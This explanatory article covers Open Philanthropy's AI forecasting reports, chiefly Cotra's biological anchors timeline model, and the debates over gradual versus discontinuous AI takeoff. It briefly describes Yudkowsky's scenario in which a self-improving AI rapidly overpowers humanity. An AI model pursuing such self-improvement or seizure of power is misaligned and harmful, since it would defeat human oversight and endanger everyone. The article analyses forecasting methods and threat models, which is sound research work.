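# Open Philanthropy's AI forecasting reports and the spread of gradual takeoff assumptions

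## Open Philanthropy and the dispute over how fast AI would take off

Open Philanthropy was a grantmaking organisation in San Francisco that, from the mid-2010s, paid for much of the research on risks from advanced AI. Between 2020 and 2023 its staff published a series of long quantitative reports about *transformative AI*, their term for AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Most of the reports concern *timelines*, forecasts of when AI will reach a given level. One deals with *takeoff*, the period when AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it.

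Researchers had argued about the speed of takeoff for more than a decade before the reports came out. Gradualists expect AI's abilities and effects to rise continuously, so that somewhat weaker systems change the world before the strongest ones exist. Proponents of discontinuous takeoff think AI may jump from modest to overwhelming capability with little visible warning, an event nicknamed "foom". Open Philanthropy's forecasters mostly worked within the gradualist view. Critics have since charged that the funder's models gave that view an advantage that the arguments for it did not justify.

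### The funder and its reports

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Nearly all the money it directed in those years belonged to Tuna and Moskovitz. On 18 November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and said in its announcement, Coefficient Giving (2025), that it had helped the couple give away over $4 billion. The renaming was accompanied by a push to serve other donors, but the organisation began working with them in earnest only in 2024, after the last of the forecasting reports.

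Open Philanthropy's share of AI safety funding around 2020 is hard to pin down. The best public figure is what 80,000 Hours calls a rough estimate for 2019, published in *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021). (80,000 Hours gives career advice within effective altruism, the movement that tries to direct giving by evidence and calculation.) It puts spending on risks from AI at $40 million a year, out of $416 million for all causes. The estimate does not split the $40 million by donor, but 80,000 Hours guesses that donors other than Open Philanthropy gave about $30 million of the roughly $120 million a year that went to long-term causes and movement-building. Open Philanthropy therefore supplied about three quarters of that pool, and if AI was typical of the pool, about $30 million of the $40 million. The estimate excludes donors outside the movement and AI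 companies' spending on their own safety teams.

In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly history of the field's funding, Campos and Schiff call Open Philanthropy the main grantmaker and count $330 million in grants by 2023.

In 2016, around the launch of Open Philanthropy's AI programme, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued that there was a better than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. If he was right, research on AI risk, which had few other backers, was urgent. The same money might have done more against malaria if the true chance was far smaller. Open Philanthropy used the name *worldview investigations* for long research projects on questions like this, whose answers could change how it allocated money.

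In October 2024 Open Philanthropy published a list of its staff's key writings on AI that includes five of the six reports below. The sixth, David Roodman's study of the long history of world output, belongs to the same body of work.

| Report | Author | Year | What the author tried to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Modeling the Human Trajectory* | David Roodman | 2020 | Where the long-run record of economic growth points |
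| *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* | Joe Carlsmith | 2020 | The computing power that would match a brain's abilities |
| *Forecasting transformative AI with biological anchors* | Ajeya Cotra | 2020 | When someone could afford to train transformative AI |
| *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* | Tom Davidson | 2021 | When AI might arrive, judging from past technologies |
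| *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* | Tom Davidson | 2021 | Whether growth could rise about tenfold by 2100 |
| *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* | Tom Davidson | 2023 | How long AI takes to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them |

Cotra and Davidson both base their forecasts on *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train an AI system. Only Davidson's 2023 report is about the speed of takeoff. The table leaves out Carlsmith's widely read report on whether AI systems would seek power over people, because it is mainly about how dangerous advanced AI would be.

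### Thirteen years of argument about takeoff

The dispute took its familiar form in late 2008, in a long exchange of blog posts between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In Yudkowsky's scenario, programmers build an AI that is better than they are at designing AI. It designs a better successor, which designs a better one again, and this happens so fast that within weeks, or even hours, a single system can overpower everyone else. Hanson thought this unlikely. A reviewer for the economics site Econlib (2013), who sided with Hanson, said he expected the change to be gradual and decentralised, with no dramatic advantage for whoever got there first. Neither man changed the other's view much, either in the posts or in a debate they held in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*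 later collected the posts and a transcript of that debate.

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend), took over the gradualist side. In his essay *Takeoff speeds*, published on 24 February 2018, he argued from two premises (Christiano, 2018). First, a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of human-level AI before anyone builds human-level AI itself. Second, the slightly worse version would already transform the economy and the balance of military power almost as much. Together, these premises imply that the world will be changing fast before the most powerful systems exist. Christiano named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to the historical pattern. He thought the best argument against him was the comparison of humans with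 chimpanzees, since a modest biological difference seems to have produced an enormous gap in power. He answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for the ability to do science, whereas AI developers will push for usefulness at every step.

He also proposed a test for the dispute. In the wording reproduced by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, takeoff is "slow" if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. A companion version requires an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

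Even a "slow" takeoff would be fast by ordinary standards, since doubling output in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% in recent decades. If output grows by 10, 15, 25, 40 and then 100% in successive years, it increases by a factor of about 2.2 over the first four. The four-year doubling therefore comes before the one-year doubling, and takeoff counts as slow. If growth instead runs 3, 5, 10, 30 and then 100%, output increases by a factor of only about 1.5 over the first four years, and takeoff counts as fast, even though growth rises every year in both cases.

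Christiano was less partisan than his role implies. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Its writer says he didn't realise this until he talked to Christiano.

The two camps debated at length in late 2021, in text chats that MIRI set up on Discord. Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky opened the series, with MIRI's Nate Soares as moderator. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* lists the main participants as Yudkowsky of MIRI, Ngo of OpenAI, Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky joined later. Cotra, who had published her timelines report the year before, argued directly with Yudkowsky, the leading proponent of the discontinuous view, and the transcripts were public.

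The topics MIRI records show what divided them. Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky spent three days in September partly on why anyone should expect early prototypes to have little impact. This was a challenge to Christiano's second premise, because if the first crude versions of a technology are nearly useless, you can't infer much from their coming first about how much warning you will get. Yudkowsky also argued that gradualism predicts too little variation between individual humans. His reasoning is roughly that human brains are physically very alike, so if small differences in design produced only small differences in ability, people's achievements should be more alike than they are.

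The two sides described their disagreement differently. Christiano had described fast takeoff as growth jumping from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky rejected that description. He mainly expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until everyone died, with no boom beforehand. Someone with that view could agree with Christiano about every growth figure up to that point.

### Arrival, continuity and duration

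Much of the confusion in this dispute comes from the words "slow" and "fast", which people have used for at least three different things.

In 2022, Cotra moved her central estimate for the arrival of transformative AI from around 2050 to around 2040. This revision does not by itself indicate whether progress just before arrival will be gradual or abrupt.

Progress is continuous if no step is much larger than the earlier trend would suggest. If a capability doubled every month for a year, for example, no month would break the trend, yet the total gain would be about 4,000-fold. Continuous progress can therefore be alarmingly fast for people living through it.

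Takeoff can last many years even if human-level AI arrives abruptly. If one laboratory's discovery produced human-level AI overnight, for example, shortages of chips and robots could still hold back its effects for a decade. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scheme, which AI Impacts presents alongside Christiano's test, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In Davidson's 2023 model, the period he studied lasts about three years. That is moderate in Bostrom's scheme, though it belongs on the gradualist side of the argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky.

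Christiano's test tracks world output, so it measures none of the three directly. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a short forum post, shows how the test can mislead. The part of the economy that AI drives can grow steadily for years while it is too small to noticeably affect total output, then overtake the rest. Output then jumps, and the takeoff counts as fast under the test even though the technology advanced gradually. This is a weakness in the definition for anyone who mainly wants to know whether there will be time to study weaker systems before stronger ones appear.

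Long timelines and gradual takeoff are separate beliefs, though they are easy to confuse because both sound reassuring and some people have held both. Someone could expect nothing decisive before 2070 and then a sudden breakthrough based on a new principle, or expect human-level AI within five years through many small steps. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described a grid of short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoff, and said that many at his company thought short timelines with slow takeoff were the safest combination.

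The essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the reasoning for preferring that path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The reasoning depends on a *compute overhang*, a stock of computing hardware that developers could put to use all at once. If the key methods come early, hardware is scarce and each advance has to wait for more of it, whereas if they come late, enough hardware already exists for AI to advance suddenly. On this argument, long timelines make an abrupt takeoff *more* likely. The essay's two writers say neither of them fully accepts the argument, and a commenter objected that the speed of takeoff depends mostly on the technology, so no company can simply choose it.

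Under Christiano's definition, by contrast, a shorter timeline makes a "fast" verdict more probable, because weaker AI has less time to spread through the economy first. If output first doubles within a single year in 2030, a slow takeoff requires the world economy to have already doubled over a four-year period starting no later than the beginning of 2026. A forecaster's date is therefore a poor guide to their view of takeoff, and evidence that Open Philanthropy's dates were too late would not show that it was wrong about gradualism.

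### What the critics' charge amounts to

Critics usually say that Open Philanthropy, a rich funder, commissioned models that assumed a gradual takeoff, and that the field adopted this assumption because of the funding. This complaint combines three separate claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

1. Open Philanthropy had a *house view*, a belief it acted on as an organisation whatever individual employees thought, and the reports expressed it.
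2. That view steered money, towards projects that made sense if takeoff was gradual and away from projects that did not.
3. The funder's prestige crowded out the discontinuous view, so that people dropped it, or never took it up, for reasons other than the arguments.

Open Philanthropy's 2024 list of staff writings says that the organisation has no "institutional view" on AI and that programme staff and grantees often disagree. This is some evidence against a shared view, but it is not conclusive, because the statement came more than a year after the last forecasting report and colleagues who disagree in conversation may still approve grants on a common assumption. Internal or official planning documents based on a particular forecast would be better evidence. Even then, a shared view about timelines would not amount to a shared view about takeoff.

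Campos and Schiff come close to the critics' position on funding. They write that sustained funding let Open Philanthropy express its "strategic preferences and ideology" through many channels. But they also say that the same funding sustained MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the two organisations they identify with the expectation of a sharp acceleration. A funder that wanted only gradualists in the field is unlikely to have funded both. The critics' claim therefore has to be about the proportion of funding each side received, or about what applicants believed they had to say, and checking either would require grant records and testimony.

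Crowding out is the hardest of the three to establish, because a view can also lose ground when its arguments are weak or events go against it. Campos and Schiff date the shift of influence away from MIRI, towards people who expected AI to develop more gradually, to 2015 and 2016. Christiano published his definition in 2018, Cotra's report came out in 2020 and Davidson's model of takeoff followed in 2023, so the reports cannot have started the shift, though they may have reinforced it. The dates don't rule out a role for Open Philanthropy itself. Its AI programme was getting under way in 2015 and 2016, and Campos and Schiff name Karnofsky as one of three people who embodied the new outlook.

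## The biological anchors model of when transformative AI arrives

Ajeya Cotra wrote the best known of these reports between the spring of 2019 and the summer of 2020, and released it that September as a draft for comment. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), which is more than 200 pages long, estimates when somebody could first afford the computing power to train transformative AI (TAI). Although the report is about timelines, a believer in discontinuous takeoff would reject some of its assumptions.

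Cotra counted AI as transformative if it made the world economy grow about ten times faster. In a 2021 interview for a podcast on AI risk, she told Daniel Filan that this would mean an economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. To estimate what transformative AI would cost, she imagined a single neural network, a program that learns by adjusting many numbers called parameters. Developers would train it once and then run copies wherever they were useful, and together the copies would speed up growth about tenfold.

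Her calculation has five steps.

1. Estimate the FLOP needed to train such a network with the algorithms of 2020.
2. Lower that requirement for each later year, as algorithms improve.
3. Estimate how many FLOP a dollar will buy in each year.
4. Multiply by the most that any developer would spend on one training run, which gives the affordable FLOP.
5. For each year, work out the probability that the affordable FLOP exceed the required FLOP.

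### From the brain to a training bill

Nobody had trained a transformative model by 2020, so Cotra could not look up how much computation it would take. The human brain shows that a finite amount of computation can produce general intelligence, so she estimated the amount using six clues from biology, which she called *biological anchors*.

The lifetime anchor requires the least compute. A brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, according to Carlsmith's companion report, and a person takes about a billion seconds (32 years) to reach peak productivity. Multiplying the two gives 10²⁴ FLOP, only about ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing program. Cotra thought this was far too low. Things people build tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts (she compared cameras with eyes), and machine learning systems had always needed far more practice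 than people to learn a task. She adjusted the median to 10²⁷ FLOP, then raised it to 10²⁸ by discounting the lowest estimates, reasoning that if a transformative model cost only a million dollars, someone would probably have trained one already.

The evolution anchor requires the most computation. It adds up the computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors since the first neurons, in case developers have to repeat evolution's whole search. According to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Cotra assumed about 10²¹ ancestors alive at any time, each with the brainpower of a nematode worm. The total comes to about 10⁴¹ FLOP, or ten trillion times the lifetime figure.

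Cotra put most of her weight on the three neural network anchors, which fall between these extremes. Here she assumed a network somewhat larger than the brain that learned the way networks learned in 2020. She allowed it 10¹⁶ FLOP per *subjective second*, the time the network takes to process as much as a person takes in during one second. That is ten times her figure for the brain, to allow for clumsier human design. Existing networks have a fairly stable ratio of computation to parameters, and from this she estimated about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The training requirement then follows from a formula:

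training FLOP = *F* × *H* × (*K* × *P*ᵅ)

*F* is the network's FLOP per subjective second, and *P* is its number of parameters. The expression in brackets is the number of data points the network must learn from. Cotra's central values were about 1,700 for *K* and 0.8 for α, so a network with twice as many parameters needs about 1.7 times as many data points. *H* is the *horizon length*, the number of subjective seconds of experience that make up one data point.

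Cotra applied the formula to a smaller problem, training a network to pick up an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. She assumed a network on a scale between a bee's brain and a mouse's, with 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, 3 billion parameters, and a horizon of one hour. The formula gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training, which would cost $200 million at her 2020 price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. She thought this cost explained why nobody had done it.

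The genome anchor uses the same formula with far fewer parameters. The human genome holds only about 750 million bytes, too few for evolution to have specified each synapse, and the anchor assumes that developers could likewise search over something that small. Cotra doubted this because, if it worked, the video game learner would have cost under $3 million, and she thought someone would have built one.

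| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized network, about 32 seconds per data point | 10³¹ | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-sized computation, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized network, about 9 hours per data point | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
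| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized network, about a year per data point | 10³⁸ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems in our ancestry | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

Sources disagree slightly about the medians. Epoch AI's summary gives 10³² for the short horizon and 10³⁷ for the long one, while multiplying Cotra's central inputs for the short horizon gives about 2 × 10³². A tenfold difference moves the resulting date by only three or four years, which is small compared with the overall uncertainty. Cotra told Filan that her estimates of the requirement spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

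### Why horizon length matters so much

The three neural network anchors describe the same network and differ only in horizon length. A language model completes a data point each time it guesses the next word, because it finds out at once whether it was right. A program that learns StarCraft from wins and losses may have to play for ten minutes before it gets any feedback. At the far end, Cotra told Filan, an animal lives for years before it is clear whether it has reproduced, and for evolution that whole life is one data point. The number of data points in the formula doesn't depend on the horizon, so training compute rises in direct proportion to horizon length, and a one-year horizon takes about a million times as much as a 32-second one.

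Cotra's short horizon lengths range from one second to about 17 minutes, her medium ones from about 17 minutes to about 12 days, and her long ones from about 12 days to 32 years. She called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

Her argument for long horizons starts from how inefficiently networks learn. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years, yet it was much less useful than a person in nearly every job that involves language. Cotra thought that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as quickly as people do, because it would face jobs and research problems that its training data didn't cover. She doubted that researchers could write such a learning method by hand, and thought they would more probably have to train a network to learn well (a technique called *meta-learning*). To tell which of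 two networks learns better, you have to watch both learn something. Evolution seems to have selected animals for learning ability over generations that lasted months or years, so she took a horizon of that length as a natural default.

She also listed several ways to shorten the horizon. People can reward a network for steps that they expect to pay off later. A network can also learn short pieces of reasoning and chain them together without being trained on the whole task. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota played well with a horizon of about two minutes, although a typical game lasts 20 minutes, because its excellent close combat made up for mediocre strategy.

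A realistic training run would mix horizons, and small changes to the mixture have large effects on the average horizon. In one of Cotra's versions, a fixed share of the data goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on. The average horizon is about 15 minutes when that share is 80% and 4.4 years when it is 20%. Cotra said she was very uncertain which mixture was right, and that differing intuitions about this explained much of the disagreement about timelines among the people she had talked to.

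In *Forecasting transformative AI*, his 2021 summary for lay readers, Karnofsky wrote that technical reviewers found the estimate of training costs the most contentious part of the analysis. Some of them thought the most important tasks were all among the cheapest to train a model on. Karnofsky agreed that Cotra had erred towards overestimating the cost of training.

### What the richest developer could afford

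Cotra warned that she had done "very little research" on the trends that bring the requirement and the budget together, and that she had spent less time on them than on any other main component. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes this warning. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the required compute every two to three years, up to a ceiling she set separately for each anchor. Her main evidence was an OpenAI study of image recognition, which found a 44-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2018. Efficiency doubled in well under a year and a half in that study, so she was assuming much slower progress towards transformative AI.

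She started from a hardware estimate of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020 and assumed this would double about every two and a half years, levelling off after a millionfold improvement. She expected spending on the largest training run to rise rapidly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's richest country. She based this ceiling on past national megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

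### One anchor, worked through

Cotra gave the medium-horizon anchor more weight than any other, and its median requirement is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. At 2020 prices, training would have cost 3 × 10¹⁷ dollars, thousands of times the world's yearly output.

To project that figure forward, suppose that the requirement halves every two and a half years, the middle of Cotra's range, leaving out her ceiling on algorithmic gains for now. Suppose also, using round numbers that are not hers, that the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and that American GDP starts at $21 trillion in 2020 and grows by 3% a year.

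| Year | Required FLOP | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget | Affordable FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7.5 × 10³³ | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 2030 | 1.9 × 10³³ | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | $5.7 billion | 9 × 10²⁷ |
| 2035 | 4.7 × 10³² | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | $32 billion | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| 2040 | 1.2 × 10³² | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | $181 billion | 4.6 × 10³⁰ |
| 2044 | 3.9 × 10³¹ | 7.8 × 10¹⁹ | $427 billion | 3.3 × 10³¹ |
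| 2045 | 2.9 × 10³¹ | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | $440 billion | 4.5 × 10³¹ |

In 2025 the required training compute is about 19 million times what anyone can afford. The gap then narrows by a factor of about 2.5 a year. In 2042 spending reaches 1% of GDP and can then grow only as fast as the economy, so the gap narrows by a factor of about 1.8 a year. The required compute becomes affordable in 2044.

The year depends on how fast algorithms improve:

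| Halving time of the requirement | Crossing year |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 2036 |
| 2 years | 2042 |
| 2.5 years | 2044 |
| 3 years | 2046 |
| 5 years | 2052 |
| No improvement | 2066 |

The crossing year moves by about four years across Cotra's range of two to three years. A ceiling on algorithmic gains can move it further. The example assumes that algorithms in 2044 will be more than 800 times as efficient as those of 2020. If the gains stopped at a factor of 100, the lines would not cross until 2051.

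The assumed budget for 2025 hardly matters. The lines cross in 2044 whether it is $1 billion or $10 billion, because spending reaches its limit before then in both cases, and in 2046 if it is $100 million. The choice of anchor matters far more. With the halving time back at two and a half years and no ceiling, the short-horizon median gives 2035 and the long-horizon median gives 2058.

### From crossing years to a forecast

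Each anchor in Cotra's model is a probability distribution over possible requirements, so a single crossing year is only an illustration. In the example, a developer can afford the medium-horizon anchor's median requirement by 2044, which means that about half of that anchor's probability falls on requirements the developer can afford. The anchor has a weight of 30%, so it contributes about 15 percentage points to that year's total. Cotra added up the contributions from all six anchors for every year up to 2100.

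According to Epoch AI, Cotra's results gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The probability passes 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052. She rounded her median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

She told Filan that choosing the weights was the "most subjective and fraught" part of the exercise, and that nearly all the criticism she received was about them. Some people thought the lifetime anchor was right, while others thought nothing using much less compute than evolution would work. As a check, she tried equal weights on all six anchors, then on the neural network anchors alone. The median hardly changed in either case, but the chance of transformative AI within five or ten years was quite different. The 2050 median is therefore less sensitive to the weights than the near-term probabilities, although Open Philanthropy cared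 more about the near term.

Cotra regarded the model as too aggressive for the next few years and too conservative for dates more than 50 years away. In the short run, a developer who could afford the compute might still lack the data or training environments, or run into regulation. In the long run, researchers would probably find some path other than scaling up the methods of 2020. In his companion essay, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defends the method but concedes most of the specific weaknesses that critics had pointed out to him. He treats the model as a rough limit on how long transformative AI could plausibly take if nobody finds anything cleverer than brute force. He relied on the same reading in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, where he answered Yudkowsky, who thought that comparisons with biology could not be used to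 estimate when AI would arrive at all.

### The revision of 2022

Two years later, Cotra shortened her timelines. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 (up from 15% in her 2020 estimate) and 60% by 2050. Her new median was 2040. Zach Stein-Perlman shared her post on another forum under the title *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022). A reader asked him to add the 15% chance by 2030, in case people concluded that they were safe until 2040.

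The first change Cotra listed was a lower bar for transformative AI. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could then automate the rest. For example, if human researchers would need ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI assistants that sped up their field tenfold would reduce that to one year.

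The lower bar also weakened her argument for long horizons. She still saw little evidence that anyone could cheaply train a network to learn as efficiently as a person. But an AI that writes code for machine learning experiments may not need that ability, because the work is familiar and offers plenty of examples and quick feedback. So she moved weight towards short horizons. She also put significant weight on a new, cheaper possibility in which developers could reach transformative AI mostly by scaling up language models to about the size of the brain.

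Another reason was that Cotra had underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. In the worked example, correcting this alone moves the crossing year from 2044 to 2041.

She also concluded that her trend lines had been too simple. If early systems make money, developers will invest more in chips and algorithms, and those systems may do some of the research. Progress on several benchmarks had also beaten forecasters' expectations. She judged the reasons to expect a later date, such as possible regulation and the enormous investment required, to be weaker.

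Cotra described two pressures on her own judgement. A large revision would make her earlier numbers look unreasonable, which gave her a motive to revise too little. But most of her friends already believed in short timelines, and for two years she had constantly heard that her forecast was too late and almost never that it was too early, which put social pressure on her to choose earlier dates. She did not describe any similar pressure about takeoff speed.

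The revision had little immediate effect on Open Philanthropy's spending. Cotra wrote that it was in principle a reason to move money to AI from other causes such as biological risks. But the organisation already wanted to spend more on AI than it did, and a shortage of staff to find and evaluate grants held it back.

### Where gradualism comes in

The probability of transformative AI in Cotra's model climbs smoothly from one year to the next because Cotra is uncertain how much compute is needed. The curve is not a forecast of gradual progress. A person could believe that AI will be nearly useless until the day someone trains a network with exactly the right amount of compute, and will then take over the economy within a week. If they didn't know the right amount, they could draw the same curve. The model estimates when AI will cross one threshold, and does not describe what weaker systems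 can do before then.

The model's gradualism comes from Cotra's assumption about how AI would reach that threshold. She assumed that the relationship between a network's size and the data it needs, which researchers had measured on small networks, would hold for networks up to the size of a brain. Progress would then depend on resources that grow predictably and that outsiders can track. If progress instead depends mainly on a missing insight, compute is a poor guide to the date, and the insight could arrive at any time.

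Cotra also assumed steady algorithmic progress. She distinguished incremental improvement from breakthroughs, but her model represents only the incremental kind, with the compute requirement halving every two or three years. Her treatment of the extremes also favors gradual progress. She reserved 10% for the possibility that all six anchors are too low and nothing for the possibility that they are all too high, and she gave less weight to the lowest estimates because, if so little compute were enough, somebody would already have built transformative AI. This last argument resembles Christiano's case for gradual takeoff, since both assume that developers find valuable opportunities soon after they appear, whereas Yudkowsky's scenario requires them to miss one.

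The 2020 model also leaves out any effect of AI on its own development. It assumes that algorithms, chips and budgets follow the same trends however capable AI becomes. Karnofsky listed this among the reasons the forecast might be too late, because systems short of the threshold could earn money for larger training runs or help researchers make compute cheaper. Self-improvement also drove Yudkowsky's original takeoff scenario, so a model without it cannot show whether takeoff would be fast or slow. Davidson addressed this omission in his 2023 model.

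Cotra's own opinion was more explicit than her model. In 2022 she factored AI-driven research into her timelines and still rejected the idea that AI would jump ahead by stumbling on a "deep core of intelligence". A reader asked whether the ability to automate AI research was such a core. Cotra replied that coding models already automated small parts of the work and would take over progressively larger ones. She thought this could happen quickly but didn't expect a long period of little progress followed by a sudden jump.

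People who disagree with Cotra's inputs can replace them, as a commenter pointed out on *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post in which she released the report. For example, someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can enter a trend for data. The same commenter thought the compute requirement was probably much lower than Cotra had estimated, but still called the report the best thing anyone had written on timelines. Someone who expects a sudden breakthrough can put more probability on lower compute requirements, which changes the forecast date, but the model has no input for how abruptly AI improves when it arrives.

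### How Open Philanthropy regarded the draft

Cotra opened the draft by saying it was a work in progress and did not represent Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". In her release post, she wrote that the conclusions did not reflect that view "yet", which suggests she thought they might one day. She asked readers not to spread the main graphs on social media because the numbers were still changing. Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, were advising Open Philanthropy at the time. The project grew out of discussions with them, but Cotra wrote that the conclusions were her own.

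Even so, Cotra told Filan that Open Philanthropy had already been "interim betting" on a real chance of transformative AI within 10 to 20 years, and that her research had supported the bet. The relevant threshold was Karnofsky's 10% by 2036. She said that if she had found no plausible way for transformative AI to arrive within 30 years, the organisation would have turned to slower projects, such as work with high school students or long efforts to influence political parties. Her first-hand account is fairly good evidence that Open Philanthropy had a working assumption about timelines.

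It is much weaker evidence of a shared assumption about takeoff. Cotra said that if transformative AI might be only 10 to 20 years away, a funder could guess which companies would build it and even which kinds of network they would use, and could make more specific bets. A funder who reasons this way will pay for research on today's networks, but so will one who expects a gradual takeoff and therefore sees today's systems as forerunners of the dangerous ones. Grants for work on current models could therefore have come from either belief.

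## Whether brain and evolution comparisons can date AI at all

Yudkowsky attacked Cotra's report in December 2021 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. The essay is an imaginary dialogue in which Yudkowsky argues with a series of forecasters, starting in 1988 and ending with a character called OpenPhil, whose lines he wrote himself. He thought Cotra's dates were too late, but his main claim, which he argued in four steps, was that nobody can get a date for AGI out of biology, however carefully they work.

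1. Brains and computers use energy and computation in unrelated ways, so the amount that a brain or evolution used is no guide to what AI will need.
2. The compute that AGI needs depends on the method, and nobody knows which method will work first.
3. Other people have made forecasts of this kind from other biological quantities, and the forecasts failed.
4. Forecasters tend to put AI about 30 years away whenever they happen to be writing, and Cotra did the same.

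Karnofsky answered before the end of the month. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, weighed both sides in *Biological Anchors* (2022).

### Watts, ships and FLOP

Yudkowsky thought that forecasting AGI from the brain's FLOP was the same mistake as forecasting it from the brain's power use. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use power so differently. He thought the FLOP forecast looks more reasonable only because people understand how brains and chips use energy, but don't understand how brains, or the first AGI, use computation.

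He pointed out that neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second and compensate by working in huge numbers at once, whereas a chip can carry out a billion steps a second, one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse often fails, so some work that takes a brain a lot of computation may take a chip very little.

Alexander invented a Victorian scientist who makes the same error in another field. The scientist wants to know when people will travel through space. Because the Moon already does, he asks when ships will be as big as the Moon. The largest ship of 1858 is 200 metres long, length doubles about every 18 years, and he puts the Moon's width at 350,000 metres (a tenth of the true figure). Reaching that size takes 10.8 doublings, so he predicts that space travel will begin in 2052, which is Cotra's median year because Alexander chose the inputs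 to match it. The arithmetic is correct, but a ship's length has nothing to do with whether it can reach space.

Karnofsky replied that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if watts behaved as computation does. AI would have to improve steadily as it used more power, show insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's power, and begin to succeed at vision and speech as its power use came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. There would also have to be no better measure. He thought computation met these conditions, and ship length doesn't meet anything like them.

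This is a good defence of measuring progress in FLOP but a weaker one of using the brain as a target, because knowing that AI improves with compute doesn't tell you how much compute human-level ability takes. Cotra used the brain to estimate that amount, so she needed some reason to think that engineers and evolution get similar results from similar resources.

### How far apart natural and artificial designs are

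Cotra allowed her network ten times the brain's FLOP per second, based on a short document comparing natural things with human-made ones that do the same job. The natural ones were usually better, by up to a few orders of magnitude. Alexander credits the document's table to Christiano.

The table was one of two things that persuaded Alexander to give the report any weight. He assumed that natural and artificial designs are usually within a few orders of magnitude of each other in efficiency, and that more compute fairly reliably brings progress. Given both assumptions, he wrote, his update on reading the report was not "literally zero". It was still small, because Cotra's date fell between two forecasts he already trusted, from the forecasting site Metaculus and a survey of AI experts.

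The table only weakly supports a date. Alexander noted that its estimates span five orders of magnitude. Each factor of ten in the compute requirement shifts the date by three or four years, so that spread covers 15 to 20 years. The gaps also change over time. Alexander observed that human solar power was several orders of magnitude worse than nature's a few decades ago, and may be better in a few more. A gap measured in 2020 may be quite different by the time AGI arrives.

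In the comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), a later post by Yudkowsky, one researcher defended Cotra's approach but called the support for a roughly constant gap between evolved and human designs "very small and fragile". The researcher wanted a clear rule for choosing what to measure, more artefacts, and the same comparison for 1950 and 2000. If the gap is constant, technologies in different fields must improve at similar rates, which can be checked. The researcher also wanted a theory of why the gap would be constant. One candidate is that evolution and human designers are both far from the best possible design, so the difference between them depends mostly on how much each has searched and hardly at all on the field.

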